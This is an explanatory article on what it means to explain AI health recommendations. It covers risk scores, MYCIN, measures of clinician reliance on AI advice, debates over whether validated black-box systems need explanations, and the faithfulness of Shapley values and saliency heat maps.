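# Explanation and justification requirements for AI advice in healthcare: what users need to know about where recommendations come from

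## What does it mean to explain a health recommendation made by AI?

Doctors and patients now take medical advice from several kinds of software. The simplest is the risk score, which adds up points for a patient's age and illnesses, and a guideline attaches a recommendation to the total. A machine-learning prediction model does a similar job with many more inputs, which an algorithm weights using the records of past patients. An image classifier turns a scan or photograph into a label such as "probably benign", usually with a probability. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and will reply to almost any question in ordinary language. Retrieval-based assistants give the LLM a search engine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes one for dermatology called CORA, which searches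 guidelines, textbooks and case reports and then writes an answer with linked citations. Any of these tools is usually called clinical decision support (CDS) when clinicians use it to decide about a patient's care.

The users of health AI differ at least as much as the systems do. A dermatologist can examine a mole herself and disagree with a classifier's label. A general practitioner is less able to check the label, and a patient less still. Other users are healthy people who ask a chatbot whether to worry about their blood pressure. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies covering professionals, patients and healthy people. They argue that the success of an explanation depends on the user as well as on the model, and they excluded 18 papers because the participants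 lacked the knowledge that the task required.

The request "explain this recommendation" is ambiguous. A user may want the provenance, meaning the guideline, study, patient record or training data behind the content. She may want a justification, meaning the medical reasons for thinking the advice is right for this patient. Or she may want a model explanation, which describes how the model turned its inputs into its output, or system documentation, which describes the product as a whole (its intended use, training data, validation and known limits) and is the same for every patient.

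### One patient, three sources of advice

Suppose a 72-year-old woman has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that makes clots in the heart more likely. An AI advises her to take an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting.

In Europe a doctor can reach that advice with CHA2DS2-VA, a points score for stroke risk. *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* (Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues, 2024) lists one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease and an age of 65 to 74, and two points each for an age of 75 or more and for a previous stroke or similar clot. The European guideline advises an anticoagulant at 2 points or more and advises considering one at 1 point. This patient scores 2, with one point for her age and one for her blood pressure; on her age alone, the guideline would only have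 advised considering an anticoagulant.

The sum of points in a CHA2DS2-VA score is a complete explanation of the model's output, because nothing else goes into the total, and it is easy to check. The Heart Foundation's *Definitions and points in the CHA2DS2-VA score* gives the hypertension point for a history of the condition, whether or not blood pressure is high now. If someone has left out the point because a patient's tablets keep her blood pressure normal, her doctor can see the mistake and correct it.

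The medical justification is not part of the arithmetic. Untreated atrial fibrillation raises the risk of ischaemic stroke (the kind caused by a blocked artery) fivefold, according to Rienstra and colleagues, and good evidence shows that anticoagulants prevent such strokes. The European Society of Cardiology guideline (2024) links hypertension in these patients to both stroke and major bleeding, the main danger of anticoagulants. A justification for this woman has to address both risks, but her two points cover only stroke.

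Provenance matters even for a tool this simple. The older version of the score, CHA2DS2-VASc, gives women an extra point. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* traces it to patients enrolled in a European survey in 2003 and 2004, a group some critics thought too small. The European guideline dropped the point for sex in 2024, though *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* notes that the change rests on level C evidence, the lowest grade. Britain and the United States kept the older score. *Rationale and impact*, from NICE, which writes England's guidelines, puts the threshold at 2, while the AAFP's *Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, a summary for American family doctors, puts it at 2 for men and 3 for women. The American position looks stable for now, because the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) sets out new quality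 measures that still follow the 2023 US guideline and include documenting a validated stroke risk score every year.

This patient has 3 points on the older score, so all three sets of thresholds favour treatment despite their differences. They would disagree if she didn't have high blood pressure. She would then have 1 point in Europe ("consider"), 2 in Britain (at the threshold) and 2 in the United States (below the threshold for a woman). A doctor who sees only the words "anticoagulant recommended" can't tell which of these rules produced the recommendation.

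The same advice could also come from a machine-learning model or a chatbot. The table's outputs for these two are invented but typical in form.

| | Points score | Machine-learning model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The 2024 European guideline; the age and diagnoses in her record | Her record; the past patients whose records trained the model | Whatever the user typed; training text that nobody can trace line by line; web pages, if it searches |
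| Justification | In the guideline's text | None: the output is "yearly stroke risk 4%" | A readable paragraph on clots, strokes and bleeding |
| Model explanation | 1 + 1 = 2 | A ranked list: age, kidney function, earlier hospital admissions | None, unless the user asks, and then more generated text |
| System documentation | Published studies of the score in various populations | The maker's statement of intended use, test results and limits | A general document on the LLM, perhaps with nothing on anticoagulants |

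When researchers in "explainable AI" talk about an explanation, they most often mean the ranked list in the machine-learning column. It is a poor substitute for a medical reason. If earlier admissions weigh heavily, the doctor still doesn't know whether they matter in themselves or are just more common among sicker people. It is also hard to say where this woman's 4% came from, because no single past patient accounts for it. Her doctor can only ask about the training data as a whole, such as whether it included enough women of her age, and would find the answer in the system documentation.

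The chatbot has nearly the opposite problem. It gives the most readable justification of the three, and that paragraph may be the only part of the table the patient herself can use. But the paragraph is also generated output, and its readability doesn't establish its faithfulness (how far it reflects what actually produced the advice) or its grounding (whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it). For example, a chatbot could mix up the two scores by counting the old point for female sex but applying the European threshold of 2. It could then tell a 72-year-old woman with no other risk factor that the guideline advises the drug, when under the European guideline her doctor would only consider it. Every medical reason in the paragraph could still be true, so a reader would need the provenance (which score and which edition) to catch the error.

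### MYCIN and the 1981 survey

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections by applying if-then rules the group had collected from experts. MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command to print the rule the program was working on, in code, and how colleagues then realised that an English version would help a physician. Randall Davis turned this command into WHY and added a second one, HOW.

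*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a sample consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already known (the gram stain, the rod shape and the organism's response to oxygen) and prints rule 37: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again moves up a level, to the goal of identifying the organism. The doctor can also move down a level by typing HOW, which shows where a fact came from. For the response to oxygen, the program cites rule 27, and for the gram stain, it cites the doctor's own answer to question 11.

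This was a faithful model explanation because the program logged each rule as it tried it and built its replies from the log. HOW also gave some provenance. MYCIN was weak on justification, since it could print rule 37 but contained nothing about why the rule holds, which the team called "support knowledge". An experienced physician could supply that knowledge from memory, but a student couldn't. William Clancey, who had worked on the explanations, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that spelling it out would make such a system easier to understand and modify.

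*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians, who rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked highest, at 1.42, ahead of portability at 1.14. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning scored −0.25. The physicians would therefore accept a consultant that made mistakes, but they wanted it to explain its reasons. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would probably reject a system that gives dogmatic advice.

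The result deserves some caution. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the 41% of surveyed Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians who replied. Nearly half of the sample had no experience with computers. The survey also measured what doctors thought would make a system acceptable, not what would improve their decisions. Teach and Shortliffe recommended explanations that are "understandable and persuasive", and the MYCIN team's history lists persuasion among its five reasons for explaining, along with understanding, debugging, education and acceptance. A persuasive explanation is welcome when the advice is right but hazardous when it is wrong, and asking doctors what they like will not reveal how often that happens.

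### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour that researchers have to measure by watching what people do. A patient may distrust a chatbot and follow its advice anyway. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. A user may also simply lack the knowledge to spot the error.

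The obvious measure is how often people accept right advice and refuse wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this lumps together people whom the AI persuaded and people who would have given the same answer alone. Their remedy is to record a first answer, then show the advice, then record a final answer. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict and one of the two is right, which gives two rates:

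- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the user switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the user holds firm.

Ideally both would be 100%. A user who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

Suppose doctors decide in 100 cases whether a patient should take an anticoagulant. On their own they get 70 right, and the AI gets 80 right. One version of the software gives only a recommendation, and the other adds an explanation.

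| First answer and AI advice | Cases | Finally right, plain advice | Finally right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 77 | 81 |

The explanation raises accuracy from 77% to 81%, which would look like a success in a trial that reported only accuracy. Relative AI reliance doubles from 40% to 80%, but relative self-reliance drops from 90% to 50%, so doctors now abandon five correct decisions because of the software's advice, up from one. The version with the explanation even passes the stricter test of appropriate reliance that Schemmer and colleagues propose, which requires human and AI together to beat either alone. Its 81% accuracy is above the AI's 80%, while the version without the explanation falls short at 77%.

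The gain also depends on the mix of cases. In another clinic, the same software might be right in only 65 of 100 cases, with both the doctor and the AI right in 50, only the doctor in 20, only the AI in 15, and neither in 15. If the doctors switch and hold firm at the same rates as before, plain advice now leads to 74 correct decisions (50 + 6 + 18) and explained advice to 72 (50 + 12 + 10), so adding the explanation results in two fewer correct decisions.

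Definitions of overreliance vary, which makes published figures hard to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older measure, ten used the two rates above, and two used a scheme that tracks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The older measure counts every wrong recommendation that the user follows, including those where the user was wrong to begin with. In the first invented clinic, overreliance under plain advice is 11 cases out of 20 (55%) by the older measure and 1 out of 10 by the newer one. Of the 22 experiments, 20 tested novices, so most of this evidence has little direct bearing on clinicians.

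*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The interval for the drop in self-reliance was wide, from 1 to 25%, but excluded zero.

Chanda and colleagues ran a similar test with 46 physicians in dermatology, whose average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw CORA's answers. The physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the decisions where they were wrong and it was right (relative AI reliance), and kept their own in 64.6% of those where they were right and it was wrong (relative self-reliance). Pure automation bias would have pushed the second figure towards zero, so these physicians were clearly exercising some judgement, but they still gave up about a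 third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. Average accuracy still rose, largely because there were 171 decisions where the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and only 48 where the physician was right and CORA was wrong.

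## Is an explanation needed if the system has been shown to work?

Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists have argued for years over whether an AI system that has been shown to work also needs an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question and found no consensus and no movement towards one. They describe two camps. Reliabilists follow the philosopher Alex John London, who puts proven accuracy ahead of explanation. Principlists follow Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four established principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). Both camps mostly use "explanation" to mean a model explanation.

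### The case for relying on test results

London's 2019 argument begins with how little medicine knows about causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Both drugs stayed in use because patients got better. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, London writes that findings from rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. One of his examples is radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred to smaller operations on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false, but until then any surgeon could have given a patient a clear and sensible explanation for the operation.

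London also points out that if a hospital rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they didn't need.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also prefer rigorous validation, but they object to the explanation methods themselves. They think these methods can help describe a model in general but can't help judge the result for one patient, because the user has to guess whether the explanation makes sense. A heat map on a scan, for instance, colours the region that most affected the output without showing what in that region mattered. A radiologist who sees colour over a kidney can't tell whether the software responded to the kidney or to something irrelevant in the same spot. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why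 we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, concede this for images but reply that health records are different, because an entry such as blood glucose has a meaning that a doctor can assess.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the reliabilist side its most developed theory in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They start by objecting to the use of one program to explain another. Suppose an opaque algorithm classifies skin cancers, and a second program reports that the algorithm relied on the mole's size, shape and colour. The doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque, so she is no better off.

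Their alternative is "computational reliabilism". A doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. For an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses, the evidence of reliability would be of four kinds:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks that the results are not an artefact of the model;
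- a history of successful and failed implementations;
- expert judgement.

The objection about the second program is sound, but it doesn't apply to a model that needs no second program, such as the CHA2DS2-VA score, where the sum of points is the model. Durán and Jongsma also waver on their main claim. Their abstract says that computational reliabilism "does not require transparency", but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability and propose it as a further indicator.

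They also don't think that a reliable result settles what to do. An algorithm may correctly predict that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The same prediction supports either choice, so the parents would still need a justification for the choice, which the algorithm's track record can't supply.

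### Readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations produced by a second program, but she draws a different conclusion. She argues that in high-stakes fields such as medicine, developers should build models that people can read directly. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) quotes her central argument that an explanation that matched an opaque model completely would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere.

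Blackman and Veerapen give a short proof that requiring an algorithm to be explainable can never raise the best possible accuracy. The explainable algorithms for a task are a subset of all the algorithms that could do it, and the best member of a subset can't beat the best member of the whole set. This is correct, but the best explainable algorithm may be as accurate as the best overall. The proof also compares the best algorithms that could exist, not the ones that a particular team will find with its own data and budget. Cinà and colleagues point to a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods while remaining as easy to interpret as a conventional score. An interpretable model for images is harder to imagine, since a single pixel means nothing by itself.

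It is also unclear whether the AI's accuracy or that of the doctors using it should count. Blackman and Veerapen collect replies to London, including the point that a more accurate algorithm does not necessarily lead to better health, because people respond to its output in their own ways. In the previous section's invented clinic, the explanation changed the doctors' accuracy but not the AI's.

### Asthma and pneumonia

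In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. A neural network was the most accurate, but the team judged it unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical method (Caruana, 2017).

The warning had come from another method in the comparison, which produced readable rules. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek care sooner. Both lowered their death rate, and a system that used that rate as a measure of how much care they needed would have sent them home.

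Some invented figures show why testing might not catch this. Suppose that 10% of the pneumonia patients in the records died, but only 6% of those with asthma. Suppose also that nearly all the asthmatics had intensive care, and that 20% of them would have died without it. A model that predicts a 6% risk of death for asthmatics is right about both the old records and new ones from the same hospitals, because doctors there still treat asthmatics the same way. Its test results would be excellent until doctors began to act on its predictions.

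The case is good evidence against relying only on accuracy in past records, but weaker evidence that explanations are needed. The readable rule did not include the reason for the pattern, which had to come from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. A reader without this knowledge might have taken the rule for a medical discovery. Nobody explained the neural network, either. The team feared, with good reason, that it had picked up the same pattern, because a different model trained on the same data had produced the readable rule.

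London answers that the prediction is not an error if the task is to predict deaths under standard care, but becomes one when someone uses it to decide who needs a hospital bed. He argues that with data on each patient's treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He recommends validating a system for the specific decision it will inform and using it for nothing else. That is sound advice, but a trial that used the pneumonia model to decide who went home could have exposed the fault only by harming asthmatics. Cinà and colleagues make the better argument here, that explanations let developers discard a clinically implausible model before anyone runs a trial.

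In the 1990s, the pneumonia researchers had to choose between safety and accuracy. Later work removed that trade-off, although people sometimes cite the study as proof that a safer model must be less accurate. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem with an improved kind of generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so a person can inspect the effect of asthma on its own. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, the new model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the earlier work. It showed the asthma pattern plainly, and Caruana, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, adds that users can easily recognise and remove such patterns. Removing a wrong pattern doesn't supply the right one,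 though. If hardly any asthmatics in the records went without aggressive treatment, the records can't show how many would have died without it.

### Is a black box like a drug?

Much of the reliabilist case rests on the comparison with lithium, which holds up better in some respects than in others. The plainest difference is that lithium is a treatment, while a diagnostic system gives an opinion on a patient, and the doctor may already have her own. Hatherley and colleagues list the resulting "reconciliation problem", in which a doctor who can't see the system's reasoning has no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it. Accuracy figures help a little. In the invented clinic there were 30 cases where either the doctor or the AI was right and the other was wrong, and the AI was right in 20 of them. A doctor who always deferred to the AI would be right in two-thirds of these conflicts,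 but she couldn't tell from the figures in which third she should keep to her own judgment.

Drug trial results also apply more reliably in new settings than software test results do. A trial enrols a defined population, and doctors generally expect a similar effect in similar patients elsewhere. Software can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed specialists during its development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They think such problems call for openness about how developers built and tested a system, not for explanations of its outputs. A doctor could then compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial. This works for age or ethnicity, but neither that comparison nor a heat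 map would probably have revealed the lighting problem, whereas a trial run in the hospital itself would have.

The newest reply to the drug analogy is Stier's observation in *Lost in digitalization* (2026) that a drug's mechanism stays constant even when nobody understands it. Some AI systems are "locked" after training, but "adaptive" systems keep changing with new data after regulatory approval, so last year's trial may have tested a different product. Even a locked system can behave differently if it searches databases whose contents change, as a retrieval-based assistant may. These are good reasons to distrust old evidence, but not obviously reasons to demand explanations. A hospital could fix the version and test every update, whereas an explanation of a single recommendation would not reveal that the software had changed.

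Averages can hide failures in both drugs and software. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare condition. If it is right for 874 of the other 950 (92%) and for 26 of the 50 (52%), its overall accuracy is 90%. Researchers can break the result down by subgroup, but only if they think of the right subgroup, and with 50 patients the true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. Cinà and colleagues count the discovery of such failures among the benefits of explanation, and the asthma rule shows how a readable model can draw attention to a group that nobody had planned to check. But explanation is not a dependable way to find these failures. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations of opaque models, yet acknowledge that these may fail to detect a model's reliance on spurious correlations and may be biased themselves.

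Trials can support the claim that a system has worked for a population. Stier argues that we can still only conjecture that it works for this patient, because she has never been treated on its advice. As stated, that objection applies equally to any drug she has never taken. He is more convincing when he adds that the gap between population and patient matters less if somebody understands the algorithm. Suppose the 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation also has kidney disease. Her doctor can see that CHA2DS2-VA gives no points for it and can allow for it herself. If an opaque model reports only "yearly stroke risk 4%", the doctor doesn't know whether that figure already includes the kidney disease. A ranked list of factors would help her here.

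Blackman and Veerapen suggest clinical guidelines as another comparison. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, which in their view makes guidelines black boxes too. But guideline writers can at least grade their evidence. A doctor can see that the European guideline dropped the point for female sex on level C evidence, and she can give that change less weight.

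### What the explanation is for

Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, that opacity is a single problem with a single solution. Cinà and colleagues likewise think that the need for explanation varies from tool to tool. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of a scan might need none, while a tool that predicts complications might need one so that doctors can evaluate the reasons behind the predicted risk. A good explanation for one purpose can be useless for another, so it helps to ask what a given explanation is supposed to achieve.

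If an explanation is meant to help detect errors, a trial should test whether it improves appropriate reliance, using the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Experiments on clinicians have given mixed results. An explanation for developers needs a different trial, such as planting a known fault in a model and counting how many developers find it.

Consent is one of the main arguments for requiring explanations. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) assesses explainability against the four principles of medical ethics, including autonomy. Opponents answer that patients have always consented to treatments on the basis of risks and benefits, without learning how the treatments work. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors treat many illnesses of unknown cause, and that up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation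 for at least one symptom. The opponents seem to be right that patients can consent without knowing the mechanism.

Even when a system has been shown to work, a patient may need to know what it is designed to achieve. Durán and Jongsma discuss software that ranks treatments by how far they extend life, when the patient cares more about avoiding suffering. They attribute the problem to the lack of choice rather than the system's opacity, and want the system to offer several suitable treatments. But a patient who doesn't know that the ranking is based on length of life can't tell that it conflicts with her values. An explanation is adequate for consent if she can afterwards name her options and their main risks, and say what the ranking is based on and roughly how often the system is wrong for people like her.

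A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis has different needs. The explanation has to give her a specific claim that she can dispute, and someone with the power to change the decision has to hear her. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) traces patients' questions to three motives: a wish for certainty, surprise at the result, and suspicion that something has gone wrong. A surprised patient wants to know why she has this disease and not the one she expected, and most AI systems don't compare the two. A suspicious patient may want to know who developed the system, or may want a second opinion. Ploug and Holm conclude that technical explanations only rarely affect a patient's grounds for objecting, but they give one example in which an explanation does. A patient hears that a certain test result weighs heavily in the diagnosis, and she knows that she never had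 the test.

The argument about accountability depends on how much a doctor must understand to answer for her decision. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. Blackman and Veerapen reject the comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. But Blackman and Veerapen also think a doctor can use a black box responsibly. They argue that if she has other information, she can weigh the output against it, and if she has none, she could not have assessed an explanation anyway. The second half of this argument doesn't always hold. A doctor with no opinion of her own about a patient's stroke risk can still notice from an explanation that the score left out the patient's high blood pressure.

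Blackman and Veerapen accept that the arguments rule out black boxes that act autonomously, so their position depends heavily on doctors being free to disagree with the AI. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once AI surpasses doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation, at least by default, to align their verdicts with it. Stier expects commercial interests and time pressure to push doctors to defer as well. A doctor who usually defers can't offer her own reasoning as the explanation for what happened. For accountability, an outsider should therefore be able to establish after an injury which version of the system ran, what data it received, what it recommended and why the doctor followed it, which takes much more than a ranked list of factors behind the recommendation.

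Lastly, people may want to learn from the system. A student has learned something if she does better on later cases without the AI. A researcher may hope that an explanation will reveal an unknown medical relationship, but *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians can mistake a correlation for a cause. The relationship has to be confirmed in an independent study, and a treatment based on it needs its own trial. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heart rhythms because the mechanism made sense, but the drugs increased deaths.

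## Do AI explanations show how the recommendation was really reached?

Two of the purposes in the last section, detecting errors and establishing accountability, depend on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it describes how the model really reached its recommendation. Faithfulness is hard to judge by reading, because an explanation can be tidy even when it describes the wrong process. Knowing how the software produced the explanation helps.

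### Shapley values

The ranked list of factors beside a risk prediction often comes from Shapley values, a method that game theorists devised for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the patient's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between her prediction and the average prediction for a reference group. The method adds her inputs one at a time, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages the result over every possible order. For input i, the value is

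φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the other inputs take values from the reference group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

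Suppose an opaque model predicts stroke risk from age and blood pressure alone and estimates a yearly risk of 4% for the 72-year-old woman from the first section.

| Inputs with this patient's values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5% |
| Age 72 only | 2.5% |
| High blood pressure only | 2.0% |
| Both | 4.0% |

If age comes first, it adds 1.0 percentage point and blood pressure then adds 1.5. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 0.5 and age then adds 2.0. The averages are 1.5 points for age and 1.0 for blood pressure, which add up to the whole rise from 1.5% to 4%.

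Such a list can reveal a suspicious pattern like the one for asthma, but not the reason for it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that these methods show which features most influenced a prediction but not the associations the model has learned. The 1.0 point for blood pressure also doesn't mean that treating it would lower her risk by that much.

The list also doesn't show how one factor changes the effect of another. In the example, high blood pressure adds three times as much at age 72 as it does on average (1.5 points against 0.5), but the doctor sees only 1.0. The figures depend on the reference group too. If everyone in it were 72, age would contribute nothing and blood pressure would contribute 1.5 points, for the same patient and model. Both lists would be correct, so a list that doesn't name its reference group is hard to interpret.

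A model with 20 inputs has more than a million groups of inputs to average over, so the software usually estimates the values. Mixing one patient's inputs with other people's can also produce combinations that no real patient could have, and nobody knows whether the model's predictions for those combinations mean anything.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM is a common way to make heat maps for image classifiers. The classifier's last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which has high values wherever the network has detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM first measures how much the score for a finding would change if each cell of a map rose slightly (the gradient). It averages these gradients over the map to get the map's weight:

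αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the score for the finding, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The heat in each cell is then the weighted sum of all the maps, with negative totals set to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top, as *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes.

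Suppose the finding is fluid around the lung, and there are only two maps. One responds to a blurred lower edge of the lung and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to sharp ribs and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with values of 4 on the first map and 5 on the second gets a heat of 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, so it lights up. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which the method sets to zero. The second cell counted against the finding, but on the screen it looks the same as a cell that made no difference.

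The feature maps in a real network aren't labelled with names like "blurred edge", so a heat map shows which region influenced the model's output but not what the model inferred from it.

### Do heat maps depend on the model at all?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a heat map depends on the model it is meant to explain. One test replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The other trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. A faithful map should change a great deal in both tests. For example, if heat maps of CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

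Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, two popular methods that produce sharper maps, failed. In the first test, their maps did not change no matter how much of the network was randomised, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised much of the network, even though the positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the original.

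Later work was less critical of the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods that had failed, passed when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the checks as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing shows that a map depends on the model in some way, but not that it marks the right region.

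### The chest X-ray benchmark

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared how well heat maps and radiologists located disease. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven heat-map methods did consistently worse than the radiologists across ten common findings. For one method, Grad-CAM, the gap was widest on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and its maps were more accurate when the model was more confident. This is awkward for doctors, who probably need the most help with small findings and doubtful cases.

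Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) report a newer result on the same images in *MedicalPatchNet*. Their classifier cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately and averages the scores. The map displays these same scores, so no second program is needed to produce it. The classifier was almost as accurate as a conventional network of the same type, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The hottest point on its map fell inside the radiologists' outline 48.5% of the time on average, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the conventional network.

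Even with an exact map, the hottest point was more often outside the outline than inside. Some of these misses must reflect what the classifier really used. Because this kind of benchmark tests the model and the explanation together, a bad score doesn't show which one is at fault. A good score can also mislead. Wienholt and colleagues point out that a map that outlines the fluid correctly is still a poor explanation if the model based its output on something else. They cite a pneumonia classifier that sometimes relied on the small "L" or "R" marker that labels the patient's left or right side. Their own maps are also limited, because a neural network scores each square and nothing shows what it responded to inside the square.

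Heat maps do better on some tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM heat map fell on the tumour in 91% of 912 CT images. The heat maps' overlap with the radiologists' outlines (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.72, and the few misses were mostly very small or faint nodules.

Developers often ask clinicians whether the maps look sensible. For *PulmoX-Net*, another chest X-ray classifier, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the score provides little evidence about maps for wrong answers. It also measures how well the maps match clinicians' expectations, and a map could match them even if the model had relied on something else. Different methods can also produce different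 maps for the same model. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, on a system for detecting tuberculosis, found that Grad-CAM and another method, XRAI, usually marked similar regions but occasionally marked different ones.

### Similar cases and medical concepts

Some systems explain an output by showing past cases. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the software retrieves the stored images whose numbers are closest to the new patient's, along with their confirmed diagnoses. If 7 of the 10 retrieved moles were melanomas, the doctor can look at all ten and decide whether they resemble her patient's.

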